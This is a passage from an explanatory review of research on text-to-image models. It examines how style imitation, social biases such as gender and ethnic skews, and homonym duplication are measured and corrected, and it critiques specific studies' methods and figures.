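Somepalli and colleagues then prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for paintings in the style of 96 artists. Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high, while the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski scored low, although Stable Diffusion 1.4 had imitated him well. After finishing the study, the team learned from a news report that the developers had excluded Rutkowski's work from version 2.1's training data.

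The measure thus detected a real difference between the models, but the cause is less certain. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which may not connect Rutkowski's name with his pictures. A low score for a named artist shows that the name no longer produces the style, but the model might still be able to produce it.

The measure was less accurate when the prompt specified the subject. In another experiment, the team generated images in the style of various artists and, for each one, looked up the nearest image in their tagged collection. The table gives the share of these nearest images that were tagged with the right artist.

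| Subject in the prompt | CSD | Unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Woman | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| House | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Dog | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The drop may occur because the model imitates an artist less well when it has to paint something the artist rarely painted, or because the measure depends partly on the subject. Somepalli and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. Among artists whom the model imitated well, the styles of those with more varied work tended to carry over better to pictures of dogs (a correlation of 0.57). But if the measure responds to subjects, a generated picture of a garden pond could score high for Monet because of the pond.

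Other measures of style don't use the tagged collection. *DiffSim* (2024) compares the style of two images using the features of a diffusion model, without further training. *Unsupervised Learning of Artistic Styles with Archetypal Style Analysis* (2018) comes closer to what Conceptor does, but without words. It describes each painting's style as a weighted mixture of a few archetypes learned from a large collection, and links each archetype to a few paintings that a person can look at.

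### How many paintings a model needs

A model can fall back on an artist's style only if it has learned that style. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images this takes, a number they call the imitation threshold. They compared artists who appear in the training data with different frequencies, because the most direct method, training many models that each see a different number of paintings by the same artist, would cost millions of dollars.

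They took 400 classical and 400 modern artists. For each artist, they counted the training images with the name in the caption, after using CSD to discard those that didn't look like the artist's work. (Across all the artists and public figures in the study, only about 60% of the images with a name in the caption showed the named person or the named artist's style.) They then generated 1,000 images per artist from five prompts, such as "A painting in the style of X", and used CSD again to compare these with the artist's training images. Finally, they sorted the artists by frequency and used a standard statistical method to find the first point where the average similarity jumps.

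| Model | Classical artists | Modern artists | Celebrities' faces | Politicians' faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 | 198 | 364 | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 241 | 527 | 369 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these thresholds as a range of 200 to 600 images, and conclude that the models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. But three of their four thresholds for art are below 200, so the range is too high for artists.

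An art expert judged whether images imitated the styles of 20 of the artists. These judgments agreed with the threshold in 95% of cases, which is encouraging, but they came from only one person. Some artists seemed to break the rule because the count had missed an alternative name. Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared in only 19 images under his full name, but in 15,850 as "Mossa".

The method assumes that all images of an artist's work are equally useful for learning the style, and that artists with the same number of images are equally easy to imitate. The revised version, published in December 2025 as *How Many Images Does It Take?*, tests the approach more directly by training models on new concepts with varying numbers of images. The resulting thresholds differed from the estimates by up to 10%. With a fourth model and a third training dataset, the overall range of thresholds became 200 to 700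 images. The revision also stresses that a threshold applies to art styles in general and can't be calculated for Van Gogh alone.

Van Gogh, with about 213,000 images in the training data, is far above any of these thresholds, but so are many little-known artists. The unnamed style behind "a painter" could therefore come from a large number of them. Conceptor could not easily show this, since obscure artists rarely have a token of their own. "Monet" might be on the list because it is the nearest available word for a style that hundreds of painters shared.

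### Separating style from content inside the network

Panda and colleagues apply their definition of style with a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on a CLIP-type image encoder's vectors for about five million images, many of them artworks. The autoencoder has 20,480 features, and about 32 are active for a typical image. Some features respond to a subject, such as horses, and others to a visual quality, such as watercolour or strong contrasts of light and shade.

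To describe an artist, they run 40 of the artist's paintings through the autoencoder and keep only the features that are active in at least 60% of them. If $C_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ in painting $i$, the style profile is

$$V_j = 5 \times \text{the average of } C_{ij} \text{ over the paintings where } C_{ij} > 0$$

for the features they keep, and zero for all others. A feature for boats that is active in a quarter of the paintings drops out, while one for thick brushwork that is active in most of them stays. To transfer the style to a photograph with the vector $E$, they add the profile, translated back by the decoder $W$:

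$$E' = E + 2\,VW$$

An image generator, Kandinsky 2.2, then turns $E'$ into a picture.

The profiles can distinguish artists whose work looks alike. Cézanne and Renoir share many features, but thick brushwork is stronger in Cézanne's profile. Compared with three other style-transfer methods, LouvreSAE had the best scores for style and mixed scores for preserving content. The four methods used three different image generators, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference in scores.

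Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the separation of style from subject matter is incomplete. Impressionist brushwork appears mostly in pictures of landscapes, gardens and parks, so the autoencoder tends to learn the brushwork and those subjects together. The 60% rule can't correct this, because a feature for water that is active in most of Monet's paintings would pass it, just as a feature for his brushwork would.

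Panda and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for consistency across an artist's paintings. If consistency identifies style, a stricter cut-off should give a purer profile, though possibly a weaker one. The style score fell from 0.280 with a cut-off of 40% to 0.239 with 80%. Either much of an artist's style appears in only some of the works, or a looser cut-off includes the artist's favourite subjects, which raise the score. Subjects may well affect the score, since it uses CLIP to compare the picture with the phrase "A painting in [Artist Name] signature style."

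Somepalli and colleagues saw a similar mixture when they put two artists' names in one prompt for SDXL Turbo. Most of the pictures showed women, although the prompts asked only for a painting, which the researchers attribute to the artists' usual subjects. The style of the artist whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 imitated better usually dominated, whichever name came first. If several artists' styles combine in the same way behind "a painter", the image may resemble one artist's work more than an even blend.

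LouvreSAE analyses image vectors before the denoiser receives them. Two other results indicate that style is at least partly separable inside the denoiser too. Surkov and colleagues found a style-related block in SDXL Turbo, and Xu and colleagues suppressed style in diffusion transformers. Surkov and colleagues also changed pictures by switching on features in a fast version of FLUX.

None of these experiments shows which style features become active when a prompt names no artist. Researchers could test this with Kandinsky, because it turns a text prompt into an image vector before generating the image. They could run the vector for "a painter" through LouvreSAE's autoencoder and check whether the active features match Monet's profile better than other artists' profiles.

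### A painter's manner or an "oil painting" switch

Even if names such as "Monet" matter to the images of painters, Monet's style may not. The name may just add an oil painting to the picture, and any other painter's name might do the same.

The paintings disappeared when the artists' names were removed, which supports the sceptic. If the names supplied only a style, removing them should have left a painting in some other style. Conceptor also tends to give related words similar weights, so once "Monet" proves useful, the weights of other painters' names probably rise too, even if their styles have nothing to do with the pictures.

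On the other hand, Stable Diffusion 2.1 clearly distinguishes many artists when a prompt names them, so their names carry more information than "oil painting". In some of Chefer and colleagues' examples, the image still showed a canvas after the artist's name was removed, and only the painting on it changed. But a word can have a different effect in a weighted sum than in a prompt, and removing almost any heavily weighted word might have changed the painting.

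Replacing an artist's name would be more informative than removing it. A researcher could replace "Monet" with "Seurat" at the same weight, keep the seed, crop the canvas from the image and score it against both artists with CSD. If the canvas becomes less like Monet's work and more like Seurat's, the names contribute the artists' styles. If the scores barely change, or if a plain word such as "canvas" works just as well as either name, the names only make a canvas appear.

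The canvas might also be Impressionist without being closer to Monet than to Sisley, in which case the movement matters rather than the individual artist. CSD would be a poor way to test this, because Monet and Sisley are among the artists it confuses.

This experiment would still test only Conceptor's weighted sum. To test the word "painter" itself, a researcher could generate several hundred images from the plain prompt and compare the canvases in them with the work of many artists. Any garden scene in oils will look somewhat like a Monet, so the researcher would need a baseline of real paintings of the same subjects by little-known artists of the same period. If the generated canvases resemble Monet's work more than these paintings do, the model is probably drawing on his work or that of close imitators.

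### Whether current models do the same

The direct evidence that a model draws on famous artists when the prompt names none comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022. In the newer studies of style, Panda and colleagues start with an artist's paintings, and the research on imitation thresholds uses prompts that name the artist. These studies show that models can represent and reproduce individual styles, but not that a prompt like "a painter" produces one. It is therefore uncertain whether current models still draw on famous artists for such prompts.

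Training a model on captions that omit artists' names could weaken its association between "painter" and "Monet". Rewarding it for attractive images could make it favour one style, and a prompt rewriter could add an artist or movement that the user didn't name.

Researchers could compare generated canvases with artists' paintings even for commercial systems, because the comparison requires only finished images. But they would also need to see the rewritten prompt, or turn rewriting off, to know whether the artist was really unnamed.

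## Social biases inside a concept

The word "secretary" can lead a text-to-image model to depict a woman, and "painter" can lead it to draw on Monet, though neither word specifies them. A single picture of a female secretary is not evidence of a representational bias, because the link between the word and the group has to hold across many images. Before calling the images skewed, a researcher has to decide what an unskewed set would look like.

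### Biased compared with what?

In an invented example, a model draws women in 40% of its pictures of "a pharmacist". Women make up 60% of pharmacists in the researcher's country and appear in 30% of the training images with "pharmacist" in the caption.

The share of women in the model's images is 10 percentage points below an equal split and 20 points below their share of the real workforce. But it is 10 points above their share of the training data, so the model has weakened a bias relative to that data. If a developer raised the share to 50%, it would match an equal split but still be below the workforce share and move further from the training data.

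Equal shares are the easiest to apply because they require no outside data, but they depend on the list of groups. One study in this section divides people into white, Black, Asian and Indian, and another into white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, so a model could have equal shares under one list but not the other. Real-world shares depend on the country and the year, and they carry over any past exclusion from a profession. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that earlier studies used US labour statistics as a stand-in for the training data, which confuses real-world shares with training-data shares. Training-data shares are the right comparison for finding out what the model itself contributes, but they can't show whether the result is acceptable.

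### Group names in the word lists

Chefer and colleagues present five of Conceptor's decompositions as signs of possible bias:

| Concept | Words for social groups or traits | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | jews, refugee, stranger | tripod |
| Opera singer | fat, obese, overweight | soprano |
| Secretary | girl, ladies, wife, womens | clerk |
| Pastor | Nigerian | worship, gospel |
| Drinking | blonde, millennials, cheating | none |

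Chefer and colleagues don't give the words' weights, so "jews" could be near the top or bottom of its list of 50. "Secretary" and "opera singer" are also not among the 188 concepts in the main evaluation, and the researchers don't report how many of those concepts' lists contain words of this kind.

"Obese", "overweight" and "fat" may be one piece of evidence rather than three. Conceptor tends to weight similar words alike, so if one of them helps to rebuild the pictures, the others probably get a similar weight. "Nigerian" is harder to interpret, because a nationality isn't visible in a face. The word may stand for dark skin, a style of dress or a type of church. If "Kenyan" rebuilt the pictures equally well at the same weight, the model would not link pastors to Nigeria in particular.

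Once Conceptor has found such words, a user can lower their coefficients and generate new images. Chefer and colleagues did this for four concepts: three with a gender bias, and "opera singer", which the model associates with obesity. They kept lowering the coefficients until the bias was gone, and report that the concept's other features were preserved. They show results on eight seeds but give no scores.

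Eight images are too few to show that a bias is gone. If a model still drew women 70% of the time, 44% of sets of eight would contain three to five women and so look roughly balanced. The correction also applies only to the weighted sum that replaces the word, so someone who types "secretary" gets the same images as before.

### A bias that nobody can see

A researcher could find the bias in "secretary" by counting the women in the pictures. For "journalist", Chefer and colleagues make the stronger claim that Conceptor detects a connection with "Jews" that is not necessarily visible. If that is right, decomposing a concept can reveal biases that inspecting the images would miss.

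This claim is puzzling given how Conceptor learns its weights. The main part of its training objective rewards a word only if it helps the denoiser reconstruct the pictures of journalists. Either "jews" entered the list some other way, or it does affect the images, but too weakly or too rarely for a person to notice.

In the second case, the link would be a real bias of the image model. For example, Hebrew lettering might appear in the background of one picture in two hundred. This would be easy to miss in a small sample, but a count over thousands of images would reveal it.

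The word could also reflect the text encoder alone. If the encoder's embeddings of "jews" and "refugee" are similar, perhaps because both words are common in captions about war and migration, a high weight for "refugee" would also raise the weight for "jews". The association would then exist in the encoder's embeddings, but the denoiser might not use it.

The word "jews" could also be an artefact of this particular fit. Words with low weights often change between runs, so if "jews" had a low weight, another run might have replaced it with an unrelated word.

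Chefer and colleagues don't report removing "jews" from the list, which would be the obvious first check. A series of three experiments could separate the explanations:

1. Repeat the fit twenty times with new images and new starting weights, then again with "refugee" excluded. If "jews" rarely returns, it was an artefact. If it returns only when "refugee" is available, it was probably carried along by the similarity of the embeddings.
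2. Generate several hundred images with and without "jews" in the sum, using the same seeds, and do the same for another word of equal weight. Then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does no better for "jews" than for a word with no social meaning, the word has no special effect on the pictures.
3. Test the original word. The difference between the encoder's outputs for "a Jewish journalist" and "a journalist" gives a direction. Remove whatever lies along this direction from the vector for "journalist", and measure how much the denoiser's estimates change. If the vector contains the direction but the estimates barely change, the link stops at the text encoder. If the estimates change more than they do for "a Buddhist journalist", the image model uses it.

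Until someone runs such tests, the list shows only that one fit gave the word some weight. An unused link in the encoder could still matter, since another word in the prompt might make the model use it, but it would not be a bias in the pictures of journalists.

### From captions to pictures

A visible bias most likely comes from the training data. Girrbach and colleagues examined one such dataset, LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They ran a person detector over the 376 million image-caption pairs that were still available and kept nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify. They had three vision-language models label a sample and trained a classifier mainly on the images where all three agreed. They then used the classifier to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of everyone they had kept.

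On 648 images that two people also labelled, the classifier never confused men with women. It agreed only moderately with the human labels for ethnicity, but the two people agreed with each other hardly more often. The ethnicity figures are therefore less certain than the gender figures, whether the classifier or a person does the labelling.

About 42% of the people in the collection are men and 35% are women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Men appear with captions containing one of 63 crime-related words 57% more often than their overall share would suggest. People perceived as Black appear with these captions 51% more often than expected, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White people appear with them 22% less often than expected.

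To test whether models pick up such patterns, Girrbach and colleagues started with 3,710 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared in at least 100 captions in the collection. For each word, they calculated the share of women among the training images that showed only women or only men. They then generated 100 usable images per word, where possible, with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and again with 1.4, and calculated the share of women in those.

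The two shares correlated at 0.80 for both models. A straight line accounted for 64% of the variation between words in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these and similar results for CLIP by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. These percentages describe differences between words, so they don't mean that the captions cause 64% of the skew for "sailor" and something else causes the other 36%.

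It also does not show whether a model exaggerates. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, the points would still lie on a straight line, and that line would account for 100% of the variation.

The result is strong evidence that captions matter because it covers thousands of words, but it is only a correlation, since nobody rebalanced the data and retrained the model. Both versions of Stable Diffusion also learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues expect to be similar. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

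Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect links. If "journalist" often appears in captions with "refugee", and "refugee" with pictures of a particular group, the model could come to associate "journalist" with that group. Counting the training captions that contain both "journalist" and "Jews" would be a simple way to check whether the link in Conceptor's list could have come from the training data.

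### Does the model exaggerate?

A model that only copied the skew in its data would be easier to explain than one that made the skew worse. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar investigated this for 62 occupations. For each one, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

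$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

The formula measures each skew as the distance from an equal split between men and women, then subtracts the skew in the training images from the skew in the generated ones. If women appear in 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, the skews are 25 and 40 points, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations where the skew switched direction, such as from mostly men to mostly women.

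On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the skew by 12.57 points. But more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions stated it more often when it was unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics gave the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

This difference can produce apparent amplification by itself. In the engineer example, women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions state a gender, but in only 10% of the others. The prompt "an engineer" resembles the captions in the second group, and the model matches that group by drawing women in 10% of its images, as an ideal denoiser would.

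Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were closer to the prompts. In one version they excluded captions that stated a gender, in another they selected the captions worded most like the prompt, and in a third they did both.

| Training captions used | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
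| No stated gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Wording similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar wording and no stated gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The remainder varied greatly between prompts, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" in version 1.4. With the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was minimal. Guidance may account for some of the remainder by favouring the majority.

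The finding changes the explanation for the bias, but the pictures users see are still as far from equal shares of men and women as before. Most people write short prompts that don't mention gender, so they get the 10% share of women rather than the 25%.

The same mismatch affects what a word refers to. Training captions with "president" include the heads of companies, charities and sports organisations, but the short prompt produced heads of state, often American. The captions most similar to the prompt accompanied official portraits of Trump, Reagan and George H. W. Bush. This may be one reason "a president" depends on so few people.

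### Looking for the bias inside the network

Counting people in images shows that a bias exists, but not where the model stores it. DiffLens, a method by Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searches for it with a sparse autoencoder, trained on the innermost layer of the U-Net. A small classifier learns to predict a person's gender, age or race from the autoencoder's coefficients $s$. If $F(s)$ is the predicted probability of, say, "female", the score of feature $i$ is

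$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula gradually moves all the coefficients from a baseline $s'$ to their actual values and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to feature $i$ along the way. Shi and colleagues sum these scores over generated images and then, during generation, strengthen or weaken the features with the highest totals.

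DiffLens was tested on Stable Diffusion with four occupations. The table shows how far the groups' shares of the images are from equal, where zero is perfect balance. Latent Direction is an earlier method that steers the activations, and fine-tuning retrains the model.

| Attribute | Original model | DiffLens | Latent Direction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.305 | 0.050 |
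| Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.746 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.175 | 0.198 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to an average split of about 90 to 10, and 0.046 to about 53 to 47, which is a large improvement. DiffLens did much worse on race, where both rivals beat it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify precisely.

DiffLens searches for features that indicate gender in general, and Shi and colleagues run the search only once per model, not once per occupation. Strengthening a "female" feature can balance the genders in pictures of doctors, but it doesn't explain why the model drew mostly men for "doctor". DiffLens is therefore better evidence that gender can be adjusted inside the model than that the concept "doctor" contains a male part.

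#### Where two words meet in the image

In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) try to measure the link between an occupation and a group directly. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For every image, they used the cross-attention layers to map where the occupation influences the image and where the word "gender" or "race" would, although neither word was in the prompt. They kept the top 30% of locations in each map and measured overlap as the area the two maps share divided by the total area they cover. To reduce bias, BiasMap adjusts the noise estimate at every step to shrink this overlap.

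The gap in the table is the difference between the shares of men and women. Fair Diffusion, one of the compared methods, adds alternating groups to the prompts, while H-Space steers the model's activations.

| Method | Gap between men and women | Overlap of occupation and "gender" | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 | none |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 36.2 |
| H-Space | 0.09 | 0.312 | 42.9 |
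| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 | 44.9 |

Fair Diffusion made the pictures much more balanced but slightly increased the overlap. BiasMap reduced the overlap by 41%, but the gap stayed large. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can produce balanced images while its internal representations remain biased. They recommend combining the two methods and report an overlap of 0.189 for the combination, although their figures for the individual occupations average about 0.30.

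It is doubtful that the overlap measures bias at all. Two maps that each covered a random 30% of the image would already have an overlap of about 0.18. A higher value might just mean that both words relate to the person, since the prompts asked for "the face of" someone. "Journalist" had more overlap (0.434) than "nurse" (0.404), although the pictures of journalists showed men and women almost equally (a gap of 0.02) and every nurse was of the same gender. Across the 20 occupations, the overlap tends to be slightly smaller where the gap is larger, with a correlation of about −0.3.

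Chakraborty and colleagues support the measure with a different test, in which the map for "race" overlapped more with related words such as "ethnicity" than with distant ones such as "language". That suggests the overlap reflects some similarity of meaning. But a stereotype links an occupation to a particular gender, and a map for the word "gender" can't show which one.

Fair Diffusion adds words to the prompt but doesn't change how the model responds to "firefighter" alone, so the bias returns when those words are removed.

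#### Counting image codes

*Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CORTEX, a method for interpreting models that build images from a fixed set of visual codes. Each code stands for a pattern in a small patch of the picture. The team used DALL-E mini, an open model from 2021, to generate 10,000 images each of "a white doctor in the hospital" and "a black doctor in the hospital". They trained a classifier on the codes, and it told the two sets apart with 99.95% accuracy. They then identified the codes that most influenced the classifier in each image and kept the ten that came up most often for each group.

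Next they generated 2,000 images of "a doctor in the hospital". On average, an image contained 8.55 codes linked to white doctors and 2.32 linked to Black doctors. These averages depend on how many influential codes the team collected per image, which was 20 in this case. With ten, the averages were 6.61 and 2.18, and with five they were 4.80 and 2.35, so the ratio ranges from about two to nearly four. Codes linked to men were 1.6 to 2.4 times as frequent as those linked to women.

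The codes are only indirect evidence about people. A ratio of nearly four to one doesn't mean that four in five doctors are white. Some of the codes could be common in any bright hospital scene, which would raise the count regardless of who was in the picture. Counting the same codes in images of an empty hospital corridor would provide a baseline. Labeling each of the 2,000 images with the trained classifier would measure the share of each group directly.

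The direction is still plausible, because Yang and colleagues report that the neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors, and DiffusionPID also found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 associates doctors with men.

### What else a correction changes

Social traits are rarely separate in a model's features. Among the features that DiffLens selected for gender, Shi and colleagues found one for short hair and another for moustaches. A feature for people seen from the side affected both gender and age, because such pictures often showed older men. Weakening it could change a person's pose and apparent age along with their gender. The corrected pictures might then show equal numbers of men and women but introduce a new stereotype, such as women who are always young and face the camera.

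Image quality can also suffer. Latent Editing, another method that steers activations, raised Stable Diffusion's FID (lower is better) from 120 to 166 when it adjusted gender and to 201 when it adjusted age. DiffLens lowered it to 113 for gender and 99 for age, which suggests that changing a few selected features does less damage than shifting the whole activation.

With BiasMap, the damage depends on the strength of the correction. For "nurse", a tenfold increase in strength reduced the overlap from 0.340 to 0.109, but the FID rose from 43 to 109. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate the FID against the original model's images, so it measures change of any kind. Even a perfect correction would raise it, because replacing half of the female nurses with men makes the set less like the original. An increase this large probably includes real damage, but the FID can't distinguish that damage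 from the intended change.

A correction can also go too far. If it strengthens "female" features for every prompt, it will affect "a king" as well as "a doctor", even though "king" implies a gender. Testing only on occupations wouldn't reveal this. A better test would include prompts that specify a group and check that the model still follows them.

### Auditing current image systems

The experiments above used DALL-E mini and versions of Stable Diffusion from before the move to transformers and language-model encoders, so their figures don't show how biased the image systems of 2026 are. The internal methods would also need changes to work on newer systems. BiasMap takes its maps from cross-attention layers, which joint transformers don't have in the same form, and Shi and colleagues leave diffusion transformers to future work. CORTEX might suit autoregressive models that use a fixed set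 of codes, but only if their developers gave access to the codes.

Counting people in finished images works for any system. An auditor needs enough images, because the margin of error for a measured share is about 10 percentage points with 100 images and about 3 with 1,000. The auditor also has to record the prompt that reached the image model. If a prompt rewriter changes "a doctor" to "a female doctor in her fifties" half of the time, the images will look balanced whatever the image model associates with "doctor".

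Comparing results with rewriting on and off would show how much of the balance comes from the added words. Where a company doesn't allow this, an auditor can still compare the whole product's output with equal or real-world shares. To tell whether the image model has exaggerated a skew, the auditor would also need its training captions and images, which LAION made available for Stable Diffusion.

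## Two meanings of one word in one image

Pictures of "a doctor" can show different doctors, but the word means the same thing in all of them. The meaning of "crane" can change from one picture to the next, and sometimes both meanings appear in the same picture.

Polysemous words have related meanings and homonyms have unrelated ones, as *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026) explains. "Bat" is a homonym, while "crane" is a borderline case because the machine was named after the bird it resembles. Research on image generators mostly ignores the distinction.

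### Alternation, duplication and leakage

In alternation, each image shows one sense, and which one depends on the seed. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, generated 30 images of "a bass" with Stable Diffusion and got 16 musical instruments, 14 fish and no image with both. The training objective rewards this, since a photograph captioned "bass" normally shows one or the other.

A model can also draw both senses of a word in the same image. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) asked DALL-E 2 for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, and it drew both the animal and a baseball bat. They call this homonym duplication.

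In fusion, both senses shape a single object. In a picture from *Un-Doubling Diffusion* for the prompt "beetle", a car resembling a Volkswagen Beetle has the form of an insect. Published counts of duplication usually don't distinguish images with a fused object from images with two separate objects.

Concept leakage is a different error, in which a word changes an object it doesn't describe. Given "a fish and a gold ingot", DALL-E 2 made the fish golden. "Gold" has the same meaning for both objects, so this isn't a confusion of senses. Some pictures combine the two errors. For "a seal is opening a letter", DALL-E 2 drew the animal holding a sealed letter, so a second sense of "seal" appeared as a property of another object.

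### Seventeen prompts for DALL-E 2

Rassin and colleagues start from the principle that each word in a sentence has one role. "A flying bat" could refer to an animal or a wooden stick, but a person who has settled on the animal doesn't use the word again for the stick. To find out whether DALL-E 2 follows this principle, they wrote 17 prompts and generated 12 images for each. These are some of the results:

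| Prompt | Images with both senses, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A fan at a hot sports event | 12 |
| A crane carrying a heavy material, fish in the background | 12 |
| A bat is flying over a baseball stadium | 11 |
| A bass lounging in a tropical resort in space, vaporwave | 10 |
| A woman is pouring water into her glasses | 9 |
| date | 7 |
| A person with metal nails | 6 |

They report duplication in 80.3% of 216 images. The 216 is probably a slip, because 17 prompts with 12 images each make 204, and the counts they list for the individual prompts add up to 164, or 80.4% of 204.

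The researchers designed most of the prompts to trigger the effect. DALL-E 2 usually had a default sense for a word, such as the cooling device for "fan", so they added context that suggested the other sense without ruling out the default. Only "bass" and "date" produced both senses without any context. For "date", the model drew a romantic couple holding the fruit.

The added context may have caused some of the duplication by itself. A baseball stadium could lead the model to draw a baseball bat even if the prompt used another word for the animal. Rassin and colleagues report that duplication and leakage are rare once the prompt specifies the sense, and that "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produces only the animal. But this prompt also leaves out "baseball", and they give no count for it. "A fruit bat is flying over a baseball stadium" would have been a better comparison.

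### Controls for leakage

For leakage, Rassin and colleagues did use control prompts, which differ from the originals by a word or phrase meant to remove the source of the leak. In six pairs of prompts, a word that describes one object could also describe another, as "gold" could describe the fish. The shared property appeared in 97.2% of the images from the original prompts and 15.2% of those from the controls. In ten other pairs, a property of one object could appear in another, and it did so in 92.5% of the images from the originals and 6.6% of those from the controls.

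"A zebra and a street" produced a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 images, apparently because of the stripes, while the control, "a zebra and a gravel street", never did. But gravel streets rarely have crossings, so the crossings might have disappeared even if the zebra had nothing to do with them. "A horse and a street" would have tested the zebra's influence directly. The control for the golden fish, "a fish and an ingot", removes the suspected cause, and none of its images showed a golden fish.

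Leakage seems to occur even when the prompt doesn't contain the ambiguous word. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both a bird and a construction crane, but "a bird and a construction site" did not. Rassin and colleagues suggest that the model maps the description to the concept "crane" and then draws whatever belongs to that concept. It could also be ordinary leakage, in which "tall" and "long-necked" affect the construction site directly and make a tall machine with a long arm more likely.

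They also tried two smaller models informally. DALL-E mini drew only the more common sense of each homonym. Stable Diffusion produced duplication and leakage less often, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt at all.

### The superposition argument

White and Cotterell's explanation for duplication has two premises: the text encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses, called a superposition, and the denoiser can draw two things when it receives the sum of their encodings. If both are true, the encoding of "bat" contains both the animal sense and the sports equipment sense, and the denoiser can draw both.

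They compare this with machine translation. A translation program may encode "bat" in the same way, but it has to output a single French word, which settles the meaning. A denoiser only removes noise at each step, which never requires a single meaning. It could also put one sense in one part of the picture and the other elsewhere, since cross-attention uses the word separately at each location.

DALL-E 2 was not open to this kind of experiment, so they tested both premises on Stable Diffusion, which also uses a CLIP encoder.

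#### Adding two prompts together

To test the first premise, they encoded two one-word prompts separately, such as "dog" and "lake", and gave the denoiser the average of the two encodings:

$$c = 0.5\,\mathcal{C}(\text{dog}) + 0.5\,\mathcal{C}(\text{lake})$$

They did this for nine pairs of words, with 30 images per pair. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. The number of images with both ranged from 5 for "bear" and "hat" to 22 for "cat" and "tree".

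These results show that a sum can produce both things, but not how often it usually does, because White and Cotterell report only pairs for which they had already seen both appear. The pairs are also easy to combine in one scene. Six of them include scenery, such as a lake, snow or a beach, and these produced both things in 49% of images. The other three pair an animal with a hat, a crown or glasses, and these produced both in 27%. A bird and a construction crane are separate objects that don't naturally share a scene, so the rate for homonyms could be lower still.

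Other sums led to blends. "Cat" plus "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and "a completely black cat" plus "a completely white cat" produced a cat that was both black and white. White and Cotterell suspect that similar concepts interfere with each other because they share part of their representation. This would explain why only some homonyms fuse. A wading crane and a construction crane both have a long, thin outline, whereas a bass guitar looks little like a fish. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether homonyms with similar-looking senses fuse more often.

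#### Editing out one sense

To test the second premise, White and Cotterell looked for directions in the encoder's output that correspond to each sense. For "bat", they wrote sets of three sentences with the same structure, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They then took the vector for "bat" from each sentence.

The researchers compared the ambiguous sentences with the animal sentences to find a few directions in which the two kinds of vector differ. They then averaged the animal vectors along these directions and removed whatever the result had in common with the sports vectors, which left a vector $v_1$ for the animal. The same procedure with the roles reversed gave $v_2$ for the sports equipment.

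To push a new vector $v$ towards the sports sense, they delete everything in $v$ that lies in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. They then add the part of $v_2$ that is at right angles to $v_1$, stretched to the length of $v_2$:

$$\tilde v = v - \text{proj}_{\text{plane}}(v) + \frac{\lVert v_2\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\,u, \qquad u = v_2 - \text{proj}_{v_1}(v_2)$$

Here is an invented example with only two dimensions:

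$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (0.6,\,0.8), \qquad v = (0.9,\,0.3)$$

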